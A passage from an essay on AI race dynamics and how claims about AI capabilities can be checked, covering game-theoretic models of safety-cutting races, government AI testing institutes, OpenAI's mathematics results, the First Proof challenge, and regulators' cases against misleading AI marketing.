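3. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety. The highest score wins.
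4. The winner's AI works with probability *s*. Otherwise it causes a disaster for everyone.

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At an enmity of 1, the team considers losing to the rival as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams have an enmity of 1 and a maximum capability of 2. The leader has a capability of 1.8 and the other team has 1.6. If each team knows only its own capability, its best choice is to set safety at half that number. The leader knows it is strong and will probably win, so it chooses a safety level of 0.9, which leaves a 10% risk of disaster. If both teams can see both capabilities, the leader realises that its rival is close behind and cuts its safety to the size of the gap, 0.2, which raises the risk to 80%.

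Knowing a rival's capability can also make a race safer. If the leader's capability is 1.2 and the other team's is only 0.1, a leader that knows only its own capability will choose a safety level of 0.6 and run a 40% risk. If it knew how far behind the other team was, it could choose complete safety and still stay ahead.

The formulas in the paper give the average risk of disaster over all possible pairs of capabilities.

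| Two teams | Neither knows any capability | Each knows only its own | Both know both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enmity 1, maximum capability 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Enmity 0.5, maximum capability 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

Letting the teams see each other's capability makes a disaster more likely in the first row and less likely in the second. In the second row, the teams mind losing less, and cutting precautions matters more for winning than skill does. Information helps there because a weak team that can't see its rival takes large risks even when the rival is far behind. Teams are always safest when they don't even know their own capability, but a company that has just tested its model already knows it.

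Armstrong and colleagues assume that the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck. In their model of two competing states, the first state's chance of winning is

1 / (1 + exp(−m × lead))

Here *lead* is the first state's score minus the second's, and *m*, called decisiveness, measures how reliably a lead turns into victory. If the two states have equal scores and one cuts its safety by 0.1, its chance of winning rises from 50% to 52% when *m* is 1, to 65% when *m* is 6, and to 88% when *m* is 20. Few states would risk a disaster to gain two percentage points, but many might to gain 38.

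Emery-Xu and colleagues found that public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge only when small leads are likely to decide the race. In their main example, which has high enmity, public knowledge is more dangerous when *m* is above about 6. Below that, the benefit of discovering that a rival is far behind outweighs the danger of discovering that it is close.

Cases from the Cold War illustrate the result. The Soviet Union demonstrated its progress publicly by launching Sputnik in October 1957. The United States, which was close behind, gave its delayed programme higher priority and launched a satellite four months later. South Africa, by contrast, built nuclear weapons in secret and did not set off a race.

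Their missile example fits the theory less well. Soviet leaders boasted in 1957 of turning out missiles "like sausages" but did not prove it, and the US Air Force wrongly concluded that America was far behind. By 1961 the Americans had learned that the Soviet Union had four long-range missiles to their 40. According to the theory, a state that knows it is so far ahead should relax, but the United States kept building and had more than 1,000 by 1965.

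It is unclear which result applies to AI. The leading companies are close together, which is when public knowledge does the most harm. Emery-Xu and colleagues also expect decisiveness to be high when a new technology is another version of an existing one, as most frontier models are. However, both theories assume that the race has a single finish, whereas AI companies have repeatedly overtaken one another and no small lead has yet decided the race. If AI speeds up AI research enough to make a small lead permanent, the more pessimistic result will become more relevant.

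A demonstration also reveals less than either theory assumes. Competitors see the success but not the failed attempts, so they may overestimate the company and hurry more than they need to, as the Americans did in the 1950s. A company can reduce this effect by showing its results to an independent tester before publicising them. It could instead keep everything secret, but Armstrong and colleagues warn that secrecy can make it harder to build the trust that an agreement to slow down would require.

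### Who tests the models for the government?

Independent evaluations fix the main weakness of demonstrations, which is that the company chooses the task and decides which results count. The UK's AI Security Institute runs such evaluations, and it was useful in the argument over Mythos because it had no model to sell. But it has relied on companies' cooperation for early access, and it can test only for dangers that somebody has thought of.

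The American counterpart is in a weaker position. It began under Biden as the US AI Safety Institute and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), part of the Commerce Department. According to an Associated Press investigation carried by ABC News on 8 November 2026, its budget is $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's. In April the government hired a director and fired him within days. His successor resigned after a few months, and the head of the centre's parent institute has been standing in since.

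The centre has also stopped publishing its findings on how safe AI systems are. Gizmodo reported in June that the centre's ability to share them was in doubt, and in August members of Congress began asking why the reports had stopped. By then, OpenAI had called for the centre to have more money and support. An AI company can gain from a respected tester because the tester's approval would reassure customers more than the company's own claims.

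The concerns about independence grew that autumn. On 12 October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by The Information that three senior CAISSI officials would move to the White House and report to Michael Kratsios, who runs its science and technology office, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. In November, two former officials, speaking anonymously to protect current staff, told the Associated Press that CAISSI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

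Critics fear that political appointees could alter or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and perhaps more money, and both could happen. There is no public evidence that anyone has changed a result, but without published reports outsiders would be unlikely to notice.

The American government publishes the results of its car crash tests, which lets buyers and rival manufacturers examine them. Some AI findings would help attackers, so CAISI could not publish everything. It could still say which models it tested, what kinds of danger it looked for and whether the developer fixed the problems. Without these details or the government's unpublished framework for reviewing models, the public has to trust officials much as officials once had to trust the companies.

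### What the mathematicians asked OpenAI to publish

OpenAI announced on 21 September 2026 that an internal model had solved more than 100 long-standing mathematical problems. The company wrote in *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* that the pace had surprised its own mathematicians and that it wanted advice on how to release the results. The advisory group, whose nine members include Timothy Gowers, Martin Hairer and Edward Witten, asked for prompts, costs and failed attempts as well as the successes.

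OpenAI first approached some of the mathematicians about joining an external advisory board, but they decided, with OpenAI's agreement, to form an independent group instead. Hairer (2026) writes in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI* that members are unpaid and may speak freely in public, except about confidential information. The Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton provides the group's technical support.

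The request had some effect. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, published with the October release, OpenAI set out procedures for correcting papers and citations, and said it had drawn on the group's advice. It also disclosed how many problems the model had attempted, but it published few of the prompts and left outsiders to estimate the costs.

AGMAI can only advise, and a company that ignores it risks only criticism. In June, a group of researchers had already tried to set wider standards with the Leiden Declaration. According to Scientific American, the declaration called on researchers to disclose their use of AI and have all papers peer-reviewed.

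Even full disclosure would allow some selection, because the company decides what counts as an attempt. If a researcher tries a problem informally for a week and gives up, the failure may never be counted. Medical researchers deal with a similar problem by registering trials before they begin. An AI company could give an outside body its list of problems in advance, then report on every one. Publishing prompts and costs would make a demonstration more honest, but it would also help competitors copy the method, which could speed up the race between AI companies.

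### Let the audience bring the problem

Daniel Spielman of Yale University, one of the mathematicians behind First Proof, complained that almost all papers about people using language models came from the companies that make them. "It comes across as a bit of an advertisement," he said in Scientific American's *Mathematicians issue a major challenge to AI*. For First Proof's first round in February 2026, he and ten colleagues posted their own solutions encrypted, with a set date for unlocking them, so nobody could look up the answers or accuse the mathematicians of changing them later.

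The First Proof team also ran its own test of AI models on the problems. The models produced confident proofs for all ten, but only two were correct, and an almost identical proof already existed for one of those two. For another problem, the mathematician who set it had posted a sketch of the solution on their website, but the models still failed to complete it. People who choose their own tasks therefore have to check that the answers aren't already online.

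An audience that chooses the task still doesn't control how the company carries it out. OpenAI said its staff had sometimes suggested that the model retry strategies that looked promising. Howlett reported, in an article quoted in *The Future of Math Research in the Age of AI*, that the rules did not allow this kind of help. The organisers could have prevented it by running the model themselves.

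A minister could use the same idea without knowing any mathematics. Officials could take an old case file whose outcome they know, remove the ending, and watch the company run its system on it ten times. A system that succeeds only half the time would get all ten right in about one in a thousand such tests. The officials would still need someone who can tell a good answer from one that only sounds plausible, and they would learn little from ten runs on one file about how the system handles other kinds of work.

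### What happens when the claim is false?

The remedies above depend mostly on cooperation, but a company that lies to investors or customers can also face legal action. In the United States, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) protects investors and the FTC protects consumers. Both have brought cases over AI.

| Company | What the authorities said | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Delphia, an investment adviser | It claimed to use clients' data in AI predictions but did not | $225,000 penalty, March 2024 |
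| Global Predictions, an investment adviser | It falsely called itself the "first regulated AI financial advisor" | $175,000 penalty, March 2024 |
| Presto Automation, which sold an AI order-taker for drive-through restaurants | It said the product removed the need for human order-takers, but people had to help with most orders | SEC order without a fine, January 2025 |
| DoNotPay, a "robot lawyer" | It never tested whether its service was as good as a human lawyer | $193,000 payment and limits on future claims, final order in February 2025 |
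| Nate, a shopping app | Its founder raised more than $40 million by claiming that AI completed purchases, while workers did it by hand | Criminal and civil charges against the founder, April 2025 |

The penalties in the table would do little to deter a company raising billions. The DoNotPay order may be more useful than the size of its penalty suggests, because it bars the company from claiming without evidence that its service performs like a real lawyer. If regulators generally expected that kind of proof, AI companies would find it harder to call a product an "expert".

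Penalties can be much larger when a staged demonstration is part of a serious fraud. In 2018 Nikola, an American truck-maker, published a video in which its new truck appeared to drive along a road. The truck could not move under its own power and was rolling downhill. Nikola agreed in 2021 to pay $125 million to settle an SEC case over this and other misleading claims. A jury convicted Nikola's founder, Trevor Milton, of fraud, and a judge sentenced him to four years in prison, but Trump pardoned him in March 2025.

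Enforcement works best against false statements about the present, such as one about who is completing the purchases. Forecasts are harder to punish. The Bloomberg Government article suggested that an executive who sells investors a vision of AGI while knowing it is out of reach could be committing securities fraud, but a prosecutor would have to prove what the executive believed at the time. American law also protects many forecasts by listed companies if they come with adequate warnings, though not forecasts made in an initial public offering.

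Cases also take years. In December 2025, nine years after Tesla's self-driving video, California's motor-vehicle department adopted a judge's finding that the company had marketed its driver-assistance features misleadingly. By then customers had been paying for the software for years. The department gave Tesla time to change its wording before any suspension of sales.

Many demonstrations that influence policy would never lead to a legal case, because everything the audience saw was true. Neither Weil's briefing on Einstein nor OpenAI's choice of ten showpiece theorems broke any law. Officials who want to know about the failures have to ask about them before they decide.
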